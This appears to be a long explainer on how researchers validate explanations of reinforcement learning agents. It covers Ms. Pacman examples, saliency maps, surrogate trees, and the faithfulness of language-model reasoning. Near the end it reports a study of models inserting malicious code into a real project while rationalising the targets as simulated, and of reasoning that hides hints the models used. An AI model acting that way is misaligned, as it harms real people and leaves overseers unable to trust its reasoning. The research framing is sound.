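# How humans validate explanations of reinforcement learning agents

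## Reinforcement learning agents, their explanations and the claims a study can test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used it to build agents that play games and control robots. Most recent agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why an agent made a particular move. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these moves in a form people can follow, such as a highlighted image, a chart, a few video clips or a sentence. An explanation may be false, or it may be true but unhelpful. In human validation, researchers in this field show people explanations and measure what they then believe, know and do.

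### A Ms. Pacman agent at a junction

The arcade game Ms. Pacman is a convenient example that researchers in the field often use. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. A few larger energy pills briefly turn the ghosts blue, and while they are blue, Ms. Pacman can eat them too.

Suppose an agent controls Ms. Pacman and has reached a junction. The left corridor is full of dots, with a ghost beyond its far end. The right corridor is empty at first but leads to an energy pill, with two ghosts close by. The state is the input the agent receives at that moment, in this case the image on the screen. The actions are the available moves, left and right. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The reward function assigns the rewards whose total over time the agent is trained to maximise. The designer chooses these rewards,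 for example +1 for each dot, +5 for each ghost eaten and −10 for a lost life. The pill itself earns no reward, so the agent can learn to seek it only because it makes ghosts edible.

A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the move itself, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a ghost worth 5 points that is thirty moves away adds 5 × 0.99³⁰, or about 3.7. "Expects" is shorthand for an estimate that the network computes. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the program corrects the estimate after every move:

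Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap each update closes. Over many games, the value of a ghost spreads back, one move at a time, to the junction thirty moves earlier.

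Rewards of different types add up, so their expected totals add up as well. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write this as Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), where c runs over the types of reward. With invented numbers, the junction might look like this:

| Type of reward | Left corridor | Right corridor | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 9 | 4 | −5 |
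| Ghosts eaten | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| Lives lost | −4 | −3 | +1 |
| Q-value (sum) | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The agent turns right because 8 is more than 6. The 7 for ghosts is roughly what two ghosts thirty moves away would be worth. Every row is calculated as if the agent keeps following its one overall policy afterwards, so the 9 for dots is what this agent would collect in dots on the left. An agent built to eat only dots might collect more.

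Agents trained on different reward functions can make the same turn for different reasons, and someone who sees only the turn cannot tell which reason applies. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents on four reward functions. The first gave +1 per dot, and the second gave +1 per energy pill and per blue ghost. The third gave +0.5 for every time step survived. The fourth subtracted 0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent did best by dying quickly. At the junction, the first agent might turn right for the dots further on, the second for the pill and the ghosts, the third for the protection the pill brings, and the fourth to reach the two ghosts that would kill it soonest.

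### What an explanation of the turn looks like

A saliency map highlights the regions of the screen that most affect the agent's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the agent on the blurred version, records how much its output changes, and repeats this across the screen. At the junction, the pill and the nearer ghost might light up. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes several refinements. Some methods mask whole objects instead of patches. Another, SARFA, gives a region a high score only if disturbing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen action while leaving the other actions' values mostly unchanged. Even with these refinements, a highlight doesn't show how the agent is responding to a region, so a bright ghost looks the same on the map whether the agent is chasing it or running away from it.

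Reward decomposition shows the table above, usually as bars. One shorter version shows only the last column, the differences between two actions. A second keeps only the types of reward that matter most to the choice, which here would leave dots (−5) and ghosts (+6) and drop the small difference in lives. Milani and colleagues point out that the designer must split the reward before training begins, so nobody can add the explanation to a finished agent.

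A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the state that would have changed the agent's action, such as "Without the energy pill, the agent would have gone left." When the state is an image, a program has to generate the altered screen, and the result can be visibly wrong. Saulières reproduces two attempts to generate a screen on which a Ms. Pacman agent would go left instead of right. A method from 2021 produced a screen without Ms. Pacman, while one from 2023 placed her in the left part of the maze.

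Text is the most familiar form of explanation and perhaps the most misleading. A sentence such as "The agent is going right to eat the pill and then two ghosts" gives a reason for the move, whereas "The agent will move right" only describes it. Some systems produce reasons by filling in a fixed template with quantities taken from the agent itself. Others learn from examples in which people wrote down why they would have made a move, and Milani and colleagues warn that these systems can produce plausible sentences with no connection to the agent's decision process. Text can also be combined with numbers. One of the explanations that Towers and colleagues tested paired a sentence with a plot of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. Another was a video of what the agent did at a similar moment in its training.

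All of these are local explanations, accounts of one decision. A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, and a policy summary is the most watchable kind: a handful of clips that somebody can view in a minute or two. The difficulty lies in choosing the clips. A widely used rule, which Amir and Amir proposed in 2018, scores each state by how much is at stake in it:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

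The junction scores 8 − 6 = 2. A state where a ghost stands one square to the left and the corridor on the right is clear, with Q-values of −7 and 5, scores 12, so it goes into the summary first. The full rule also compares each candidate with the most similar state already chosen, to avoid repeating nearly identical clips. Milani and colleagues object that such scores favour extreme moments and give little idea of how the moments fit together. This seems right, since a viewer could watch the whole summary without seeing what the agent does most of the time.

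A decision tree is a global explanation in the form of a series of questions, such as whether an energy pill is within ten squares and, if so, whether Ms. Pacman is closer to it than any ghost. If both answers are yes, she heads for the pill. In some systems the tree is the policy, so reading it shows how the agent chooses its actions. In others, a researcher trains the tree to imitate a finished neural network. Saulières lists 10 works that use the first approach and 17 that use the second. A tree that imitates a network may act differently from it in situations missing from the tree's training examples.

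### Why delayed reward makes explanation harder

Many of these techniques come from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. When a classifier labels a photograph "cat", its input is the whole photograph, and a person can check the label. Much of the literature treats a reinforcement learning agent the same way, with the state as the input and the action as the label. But the turn to the right earns no reward for many moves. Its value comes from later events, in which the agent eats a pill, the ghosts change colour and the agent eats two of them. Whether these events happen depends on what the agent and the ghosts do next.

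Towers and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also lacks the labelled pairs of inputs and correct outputs that supervised learning has. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by asking people to predict the agent's next action, which anyone can check by running the agent. But the agent is trained to maximize the sum of rewards over an episode, which may last thousands of moves, and a person could predict many single moves correctly without understanding the plan behind them.

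Because rewards are delayed, a Q-value is a forecast, and it can be wrong. If the agent in the example rarely catches the ghosts it chases, the 7 in the table is an error. A bar chart that displays the 7 still accurately explains why the agent turned right, but it will mislead a person who reads it as a prediction of the outcome.

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning agents covers either a whole policy or a single action. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this pattern comes from research on classifiers, where explanations also cover either one decision or the entire model.

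### Four claims that need four tests

"This explanation works" can mean at least four things, and papers often slide from one to another. For the agent at the junction they are:

1. The explanation is faithful. The pill and the ghosts really do drive the turn. A researcher can test this on the agent alone, for instance by altering the input or the network and checking that the explanation changes accordingly.
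2. People understand it. After seeing it they have a better mental model, that is, a more accurate picture of how the agent works and what it will do. This needs questions with right answers, such as which way the agent will turn at a junction they have not seen.
3. People do something better with it. A developer finds a fault sooner, or a player who has the agent for a partner scores more. This needs a real task, which some people do with the explanation and others without.
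4. People rely on the agent where they should. They let it turn right when that is the better move and overrule it when it is not. This needs cases of both kinds, and a record of what people did in each.

None of these guarantees the next. A saliency map can be faithful and leave everyone guessing about the ghost. The sentence about the pill and the two ghosts is easy to understand, and people could answer questions about it perfectly well if somebody had made it up. Knowing that the agent gives up dots for ghosts may be of little use to a developer who wants to cure it of the habit: Milani and colleagues say that reward-based explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them, such as tracing which training experiences produced each estimate. And people who do whatever a mostly competent agent suggests will raise their average score while swallowing all of its mistakes. (Whether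 the agent merits reliance in the first place is a question about the agent and not about its users.)

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the second claim in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They divided 124 non-expert participants among four versions of a study built on a simple real-time strategy game: one with saliency maps, one with reward-decomposition bars, one with both and a control. Only the participants with both scored significantly higher than the control group on the quality of their mental models. This result concerns understanding and does not show whether those participants could have repaired the agent or would have known when to overrule it. Later work suggests that the finding does not generalize far even within the second claim. Towers and colleagues (2025) asked people which goal an agent was pursuing, and people did better than chance across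 the goals tested with only one of four kinds of explanation.

Asking people whether they found an explanation clear or helpful establishes what they believe about it, which is worth knowing for other reasons, but it doesn't establish any of the four claims. Milani and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation that people think is useful and one that is.

Researchers in this field use "subjective" and "objective" in two different senses. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls every measure that depends on people subjective, including how accurately they predict the agent's actions. It keeps "objective" for measures taken from the agent, such as its score or the faithfulness of the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) applies both terms to measures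 taken from people. There, a self-report is subjective, and a prediction that the researcher can mark right or wrong is objective. The second usage is more helpful here because it separates opinion from performance, but "objective evaluation" in a paper may have either meaning.

### Purpose and audience decide the test

Which of the four claims matters depends on what the explanation is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when goals are not fully specified. A reward function, for example, only approximates what the designer wants, so an agent can maximise it while doing something the designer would hate. If the designer could list all such outcomes in advance, automatic tests could check for them and nobody would need an explanation.

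Gyevnar and Towers distinguish two main purposes for explanations, debugging and teaming. Debugging covers checks before release, when developers want to confirm that the agent behaves as intended, and investigations after something has gone wrong. Studies of debugging should test whether people can work out the agent's next action, its goal, its intermediate goals, or what change in the state would alter its choice. Teaming covers the period when the agent is in use and people supervise it, receive help from it or work beside it. The natural measures for teaming are the team's score and the number of times the human and agent get in each other's way. In their example, a person plays a farmer in a small grid world and the agent plays a soldier. The person learns that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because an enemy is coming from the south, and moves closer to it while continuing to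 farm. If such explanations help, the final score should go up.

The two authors want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour". Taken literally, this definition includes explanations that make people behave worse. A confident but false sentence about the ghosts, for example, would change what a player does. The authors avoid this problem by tying each measurement to a stated goal for the system, its audience and its explanations, because without a goal a change in behaviour cannot be judged a success or a failure.

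The choice of test also limits which explanations a study can evaluate. A study that asks people to predict where the agent will move has to leave out "The agent will move right" because it gives away the answer, even though it might be just what a human teammate needs. Likewise, a study that asks people to identify the agent's goal has to leave out any sentence that states it. A method can therefore look weak, or be missing from a comparison, because the researchers picked a test that did not suit it.

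The audience also matters. The developer of the Ms. Pacman agent knows what a Q-value is and can spend an afternoon on one chart, while a player has about a second. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that the kind of explanation a task requires depends on factors including the person's expertise, the time available, and whether the person needs a reason for one decision or an overall picture. They also suggest that specialists may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms what they already know, which is one reason to be careful with experts' approval.

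Doshi-Velez and Kim's best-known contribution is a division of evaluations into three levels. An application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with the people who would use it, on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. They recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy for quality, such as how few branches a decision tree has. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once the proxy has been validated in studies with people.

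They ask that a study's claim match its level of evaluation. Almost no one supervises a Ms. Pacman agent as part of their job, so a study that uses one is almost always human-grounded, however many people take part. Such a study can support a general claim, for example that people read bar charts of expected reward more accurately than saliency maps. It cannot show that the same charts would help an engineer in a power grid control room, who knows more, has other things to attend to and faces more serious consequences for a mistake.

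### How rarely researchers consult people

Milani and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in 2022, of which 12 (24 per cent) included a user study. Saulières reports user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23 per cent) in a survey that first appeared in 2025 and covers papers up to 2024. The two collections overlap and their compilers chose papers in different ways, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that user studies have remained about as common. The second figure also calls for a little caution because Saulières gives the same number, 55, for papers that compare methods with one another.

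Across explainable AI as a whole, the share looks far smaller. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers, found 253 that used terms such as "user experiment", and confirmed some form of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total. A keyword search misses studies that use other terms, so 0.7 per cent is probably too low. It is also not comparable with the figures above, which come from collections that a reviewer read and sorted.

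Papers without human participants offer other kinds of evidence. Qing and colleagues tabulate 21 works on agents with a readable policy or value function, such as a decision tree or a short formula. For all 21, they record a measure of the agent's performance and a description of the explanation, typically an example with the authors' commentary. Only one has a recorded test of whether people could predict what the agent would do. Limited resources explain some of this gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that even a simple experiment with human participants takes money, time and ethical approval that may be beyond a machine learning researcher's means.

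## Checking the explanation against the agent before asking people

A researcher who can't afford participants can still test the first of the four claims, that an explanation is faithful, because the test needs only the agent. Researchers who can afford participants should also run this test first, because people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, however many are asked.

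### What a viewer cannot see

At the Ms. Pacman junction, the agent that earns reward for pills and blue ghosts and the agent that does best by dying quickly both turn right. The same explanation could be given for both turns: "The agent is going right to eat the pill and then two ghosts." It is true of the first agent and false of the second, but a viewer sees the same screen, turn and explanation in both cases. The viewer therefore has no grounds for judging the two explanations differently, and giving both the same verdict will be wrong for one of them.

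More footage would help here, since the second agent will soon run into a ghost. It would help less with the agent that earns reward for staying alive, which also has reason to eat pills and might pass for a ghost hunter for a long time. Viewers have only the behaviour to compare with the explanation, so they judge its plausibility, roughly whether the stated reason would make a sensible player turn right. They can therefore give a made-up reason a high rating. To learn what causes the behaviour, somebody has to change a possible cause and watch what the agent does.

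### Forty-six claims about saliency maps

In the early years of the field, few researchers checked their explanations against the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave other experimental evidence for only three of the claims. The 11 papers date from 2015 to 2019, so the count is a poor guide to practice today.

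Some of the claims attribute human thoughts to the agent. One team saw the highlight on a racing game's saliency map move from the other cars to the mileage board with 13 cars left to pass, and wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another wrote that an agent in an underwater game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show this to be false.

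One of the three supported claims concerns Ms. Pacman. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their maps that an agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra dot next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past the dot and repeated its old moves, which gave them evidence of memorisation that the maps alone had not.

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such hunch into a fixed form:

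{things on the screen} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

Their first example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. One of the best-known stories in reinforcement learning is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and a saliency map that highlights the area around the tunnel seems to confirm it. In the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in paddle movements that send the ball towards it.

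Saliency methods already intervene in a sense by blurring or masking part of the image, but the game could never draw the resulting screen, and the network's response to an image so unlike its training may mean very little. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can place every object. They reasoned that the trained network stays fixed, so if brightness around a tunnel on a saliency map means that the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should stay about as bright wherever it is. They tried this with maps made in three ways: by blurring patches, by masking whole objects and by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

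Shifting the bricks sideways made the tunnel less salient on the left and more salient on the right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained the difference, but moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience depended on its location, so the saliency map no longer supports the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. A narrower claim, about tunnels on one side of the screen, could still be true.

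The second example comes from Amidar, a maze game much like Ms. Pacman. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Amidar unfolds in the same way each time, so perhaps the agent had learned to use the score as a guide to how far along its route it was. The experimenters tampered with the number in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. All four changed how much reward the agent earned over 50 runs, typically because it died early. Yet the score stayed about as salient as before. With the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The text and the appendix disagree about which of these correlations are statistically significant, but none is large.)

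I think this result partly supports the map, because the score did matter to the agent, as the bright region suggested. But the map didn't show how the score mattered, because it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or on course to die early.

In the third example, enemies in Amidar seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away. With the object saliency maps, they found no consistent relation between distance and saliency in the recorded frames, and the correlations after they moved the enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04.

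The blur maps in the appendix are more instructive. In the recorded frames, all five enemies tended to be somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, the correlation was no longer statistically significant for four of the five and shrank to −0.13 for the other. A careful observer who ran a regression on a thousand recorded frames would therefore have accepted the hunch. The experiment counts only against the inference from brightness, and the agent may still dodge nearby enemies very well.

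This evidence comes from only two games and one training method, and other kinds of saliency map, such as SARFA, would need separate tests. Still, the advice to use saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation seems sound, especially since people misread such maps when Towers and colleagues asked them in 2025 to identify an agent's goal.

### From a hunch to a test

The same procedure works at the junction. Suppose a map highlights the pill and the two ghosts, and somebody proposes that the agent has learned that pills make ghosts edible and so prefers pills with ghosts nearby. Before making each change, the researcher writes down what should happen, because almost any outcome can look like confirmation afterwards. If the explanation is right, the agent should turn left when the pill is removed, and also when the pill stays but both ghosts are moved to the far side of the maze. An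 agent that turns right to reach the dots further on, or to die quickly, will probably still do so without the pill, and the explanation then fails for that agent.

The second change, moving the ghosts, takes away the danger on the right as well as the prey, so if the agent turns differently, either loss might be the reason. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that alters more than the experimenter intended. The remedy is to make several changes with different side effects. Removing the pill, for instance, leaves the ghosts where they are.

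This method can't be used on every agent because it requires a simulator that can start from an arbitrary state, which a robot in a warehouse does not offer. Atrey and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes edit the image instead of the game. They also warn that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with a memory, because these agents retain information from one version of the screen when they see the next.

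### When 98 per cent agreement misleads

A decision tree that imitates a neural network can come with a number that seems to settle its faithfulness. Researchers call such a tree a surrogate, and its fidelity score is the share of sampled states in which the tree π̂ and the policy π choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states sampled)

Imagine a tree that agrees with a Ms. Pacman agent in 9,800 of 10,000 states. All 200 disagreements fall just before a collision with a ghost, where the tree turns away and the agent keeps going. If the sample contains 250 states of this kind, the 98 per cent breaks down as follows:

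| States | Number | Same action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a collision | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| All others | 9,750 | 9,750 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The agent mostly doesn't dodge ghosts, but anyone who reads this tree will conclude that it does, and the high score gives them a reason not to check.

Weighting the states by importance can make the agreement score more informative. Milani and colleagues describe VIPER, a method that trains its trees mainly on critical states, those with a large gap between the value of the state and the Q-value of the worst action. For an agent that always takes its best action, this gap equals the importance score I(s) that policy summaries use. Suppose the states before a collision score 12 each and the others 2. Weighted agreement is then 1 − (200 × 12)/(250 × 12 + 9,750 × 2), or about 89 per cent. That is a better warning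 than 98 per cent, but it still hides the 20 per cent agreement in the states before a collision. The weights also depend on the agent's own Q-values. An agent that walks into ghosts may never have learned that those states are dangerous, in which case its Q-values there will be close together and the states that matter will get little weight. It is safer for the researcher to decide which situations matter and report agreement for each.

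A score also needs a baseline. Ms. Pacman spends most of her time in corridors, where it usually makes sense to keep going, so a one-rule tree that always does so might agree with the agent nine times out of ten. Small rates of disagreement also add up over a game. If a tree disagreed with the agent on 2 per cent of moves, spread at random, there would be about an 87 per cent chance of at least one disagreement within 100 moves.

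Even perfect agreement on the sample would show only that the tree and the network choose the same actions in those states. The tree might split on how many dots are left while the network responds to the ghosts, and the two would agree as long as dots and ghosts varied together. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate explains the approximation, not the original policy. Altered states like those Atrey and colleagues used are a good place to look for the difference, since they separate features that usually vary together.

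### Rosenfeld's case for computed measures

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more general case against relying on user studies. Many explanations come from a second model, built after the fact, whose logic differs from the agent's. Rosenfeld borrows a dilemma from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: if the logic differs, it is unclear what a user study of the explanation evaluates, and if the logic is the same, the readable model could replace the opaque one. A user who is happy with an unfaithful explanation may be showing confirmation bias. Rosenfeld also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform worse.

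Rosenfeld proposes four measures that a researcher can compute without participants:

- D is the difference in performance between the opaque model and a transparent one. If an opaque model for diagnosing cancer is 99.5 per cent accurate and the best transparent model 95.5 per cent, D is 0.04. Whoever chooses between them has to decide whether transparency is worth four points of accuracy.
- R counts the rules in the explanation and, if they exceed an allowance c, charges a total penalty of λ × (rules − c). With λ at 0.005 and c at 1, five rules cost 0.02.
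- F does the same for the number of input features. Rosenfeld suggests that an allowance of about seven might suit people's limited short-term memory.
- S measures stability. The researcher resamples the data slightly, generates the explanation again and compares the two on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

Rosenfeld's argument against relying on people's opinions is stronger than the case for the measures proposed instead. D compares scores, and two agents can earn the same score in different ways, so Rosenfeld is wrong to treat models with no difference in performance as equivalent. A tree could match the agent's average score while losing lives in different places. Stability is a flawed measure too, because an explanation can stay the same when it should change. The Amidar maps, for example, barely changed while the agent's play deteriorated. Rosenfeld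 does mention a check for this, which is to scramble the labels in the training data. If the explanation looks the same afterwards, it does not depend on what the model learned and is worthless.

The main objection to the four measures is that none of them shows whether a person understands the agent. "The agent does whatever it expects to earn the most reward" is a single rule and perfectly stable, but it doesn't help a player predict the next turn. Rosenfeld partly concedes this by leaving the size of the penalties, the allowances and the acceptable loss of performance to user studies. Those choices also let a researcher's preferences influence the results, so it is hard to accept that the measures "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias". The measures work best as a filter. An explanation that fails a check on the agent isn't worth showing to participants, except in a study of how people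 respond to bad explanations. If an explanation passes, researchers still have to show that it is useful to somebody.

### Reasons that people would have given

Written explanations are the hardest to check by inspection, because fluent text usually sounds plausible. Ehsan and colleagues (2018) built one of the systems that learn from people's written reasons for moves. This training rewards the system for writing what a person would have written and does not use the agent's Q-values.

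Suppose such a system were given only the screen and the move from each of the four Ms. Pacman agents that turn right for four different reasons. It would receive the same input each time, so it would produce the same rationale for all four, apart from chance variation in wording. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationales may increase trust without justifying it.

The human explanations used as examples may not be faithful either. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the processes behind their own judgements and explain them using general beliefs about how decisions are made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this lesson to machines, whose reports can also be coherent without being accurate. A system that learns from human explanations may therefore be imitating people's guesses about how they made their judgements.

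### The reasoning text of language models

The most widely read explanations of this kind now come from language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Such a model is also an agent whose state is the text so far and whose actions each add a word or part of a word. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not directly favour an accurate account of how the model reached that answer.

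The usual test is an intervention in which the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases.

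Acknowledgement rates varied widely around the average, from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. Rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a false reminder that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues had reported much lower figures in 2025, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young reports 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

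*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) showed that the scoring method alone can change the result by a wide margin. On the same 10,276 cases, a search for telltale phrases rated 74.4 per cent faithful, and adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by that combined method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. The two methods differed most on cases involving a professor's opinion, where the combined method rated 97.3 per cent faithful and Sonnet rated 53.9 per cent. Sonnet required evidence that the answer depended on the professor's opinion and did not count a passing mention. Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct, so it would be unwise to compare faithfulness figures from different studies.

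Users usually see only the answer, which leaves out more than the reasoning does. Young's third paper on these experiments, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), looks for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and in the answer separately. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed a hint, the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither. None of one model's 819 answers contained the keywords, although 93 per cent of its reasoning texts did. Keyword matching is imprecise, since the list includes ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source", but stray matches alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A study that shows participants only the final answer therefore tests a different explanation from one that shows them the reasoning.

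*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because every explanation is selective. A text that omits the professor might still set out steps that the model used, which would make it incomplete but not false. But a reader who wants to know why the answer changed needs to be told about the hint.

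Another approach is to test whether the text affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer through the reasoning. A text can closely match the answer even though the model took the answer directly from the question and would have given it without the text. One way to check is to damage the text, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. They found that the effect on the answers of the Claude models of the time varied widely between tasks.

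*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also rationalise after the fact on ordinary, naturally worded questions with no planted hints. Reasoning models still did this, though less often than others.

### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can check some of a model's answers directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it, then ran the models on the edited texts. Larger models were much more likely to produce an edit that changed their classification. Young found that size hardly matters for whether a model mentions a hint, but that may be more a matter of habit, whereas predicting the effect of an edit is a skill.

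Answers about a model's internal state are harder to check. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to be grounded, meaning that a change in the internal property would change the report. This applies the logic of the Breakout experiment to sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel used similar reasoning in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) to re-examine two results that seemed to show introspection.

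In the first study, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the labels just as well from the input alone, so the models could have predicted them without examining their own activity. In the second study, from 2025, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had inserted a concept into their activity. Singh and colleagues could not test those models, so they used four with downloadable weights and added a control in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported an insertion in the control too. They seem to have been detecting that something was unusual rather than identifying what had happened inside them.

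In a more encouraging 2025 experiment, described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision and found that the models could report those weights accurately. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models learned to act on a set of preferences much earlier in training than they learned to describe them faithfully. A self-report that was accurate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for another that behaves the same way.

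A model can also answer a question correctly and then act against its answer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. The model continues a long task from a summary of its earlier work, so they wrote edited versions of this summary that added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From each version, they either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

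After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, out of six others tested, also often attacked in circumstances where their answers called the attack harmful.

The reasoning text gave limited warning of attacks, mentioning possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included one, depending on the model. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for doubting it. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was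 simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but concede that they have only indirect evidence of its cause.

They also caution that the experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks, that the models sometimes suspected a simulation, and that the reasoning and the answers both come from the model under study. The last concern applies less to the gap between what the models said and what they did, because the researchers observed the attacks directly. Someone who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have mispredicted its behaviour, because it gave the right answer about the maintainer.

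## Collecting ratings and running usability sessions

An explanation that passes a check against the agent still has to work for the people who read it, and the easiest way to learn what they think of it is to ask them. After a few rounds with the reward bars at the Ms. Pacman junction, players can report whether the bars were clear, how much effort they took to read, whether they would have preferred a sentence, and whether they would look at the bars in a real game. A well-worded question is a good way to learn these things because they are facts about the players themselves.

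Players can't tell whether the 7 for ghosts is the number the network computed. They also judge their own understanding poorly, since misreading a chart tends to feel much like reading it correctly. In Towers and colleagues' goal-identification study, for example, participants were generally more confident than accurate.

### Agreement scales and their conditions of use

Most ratings come from agreement scales. The participant reads a statement and picks one of five or seven points, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The points have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the spread of answers is more informative than an average.

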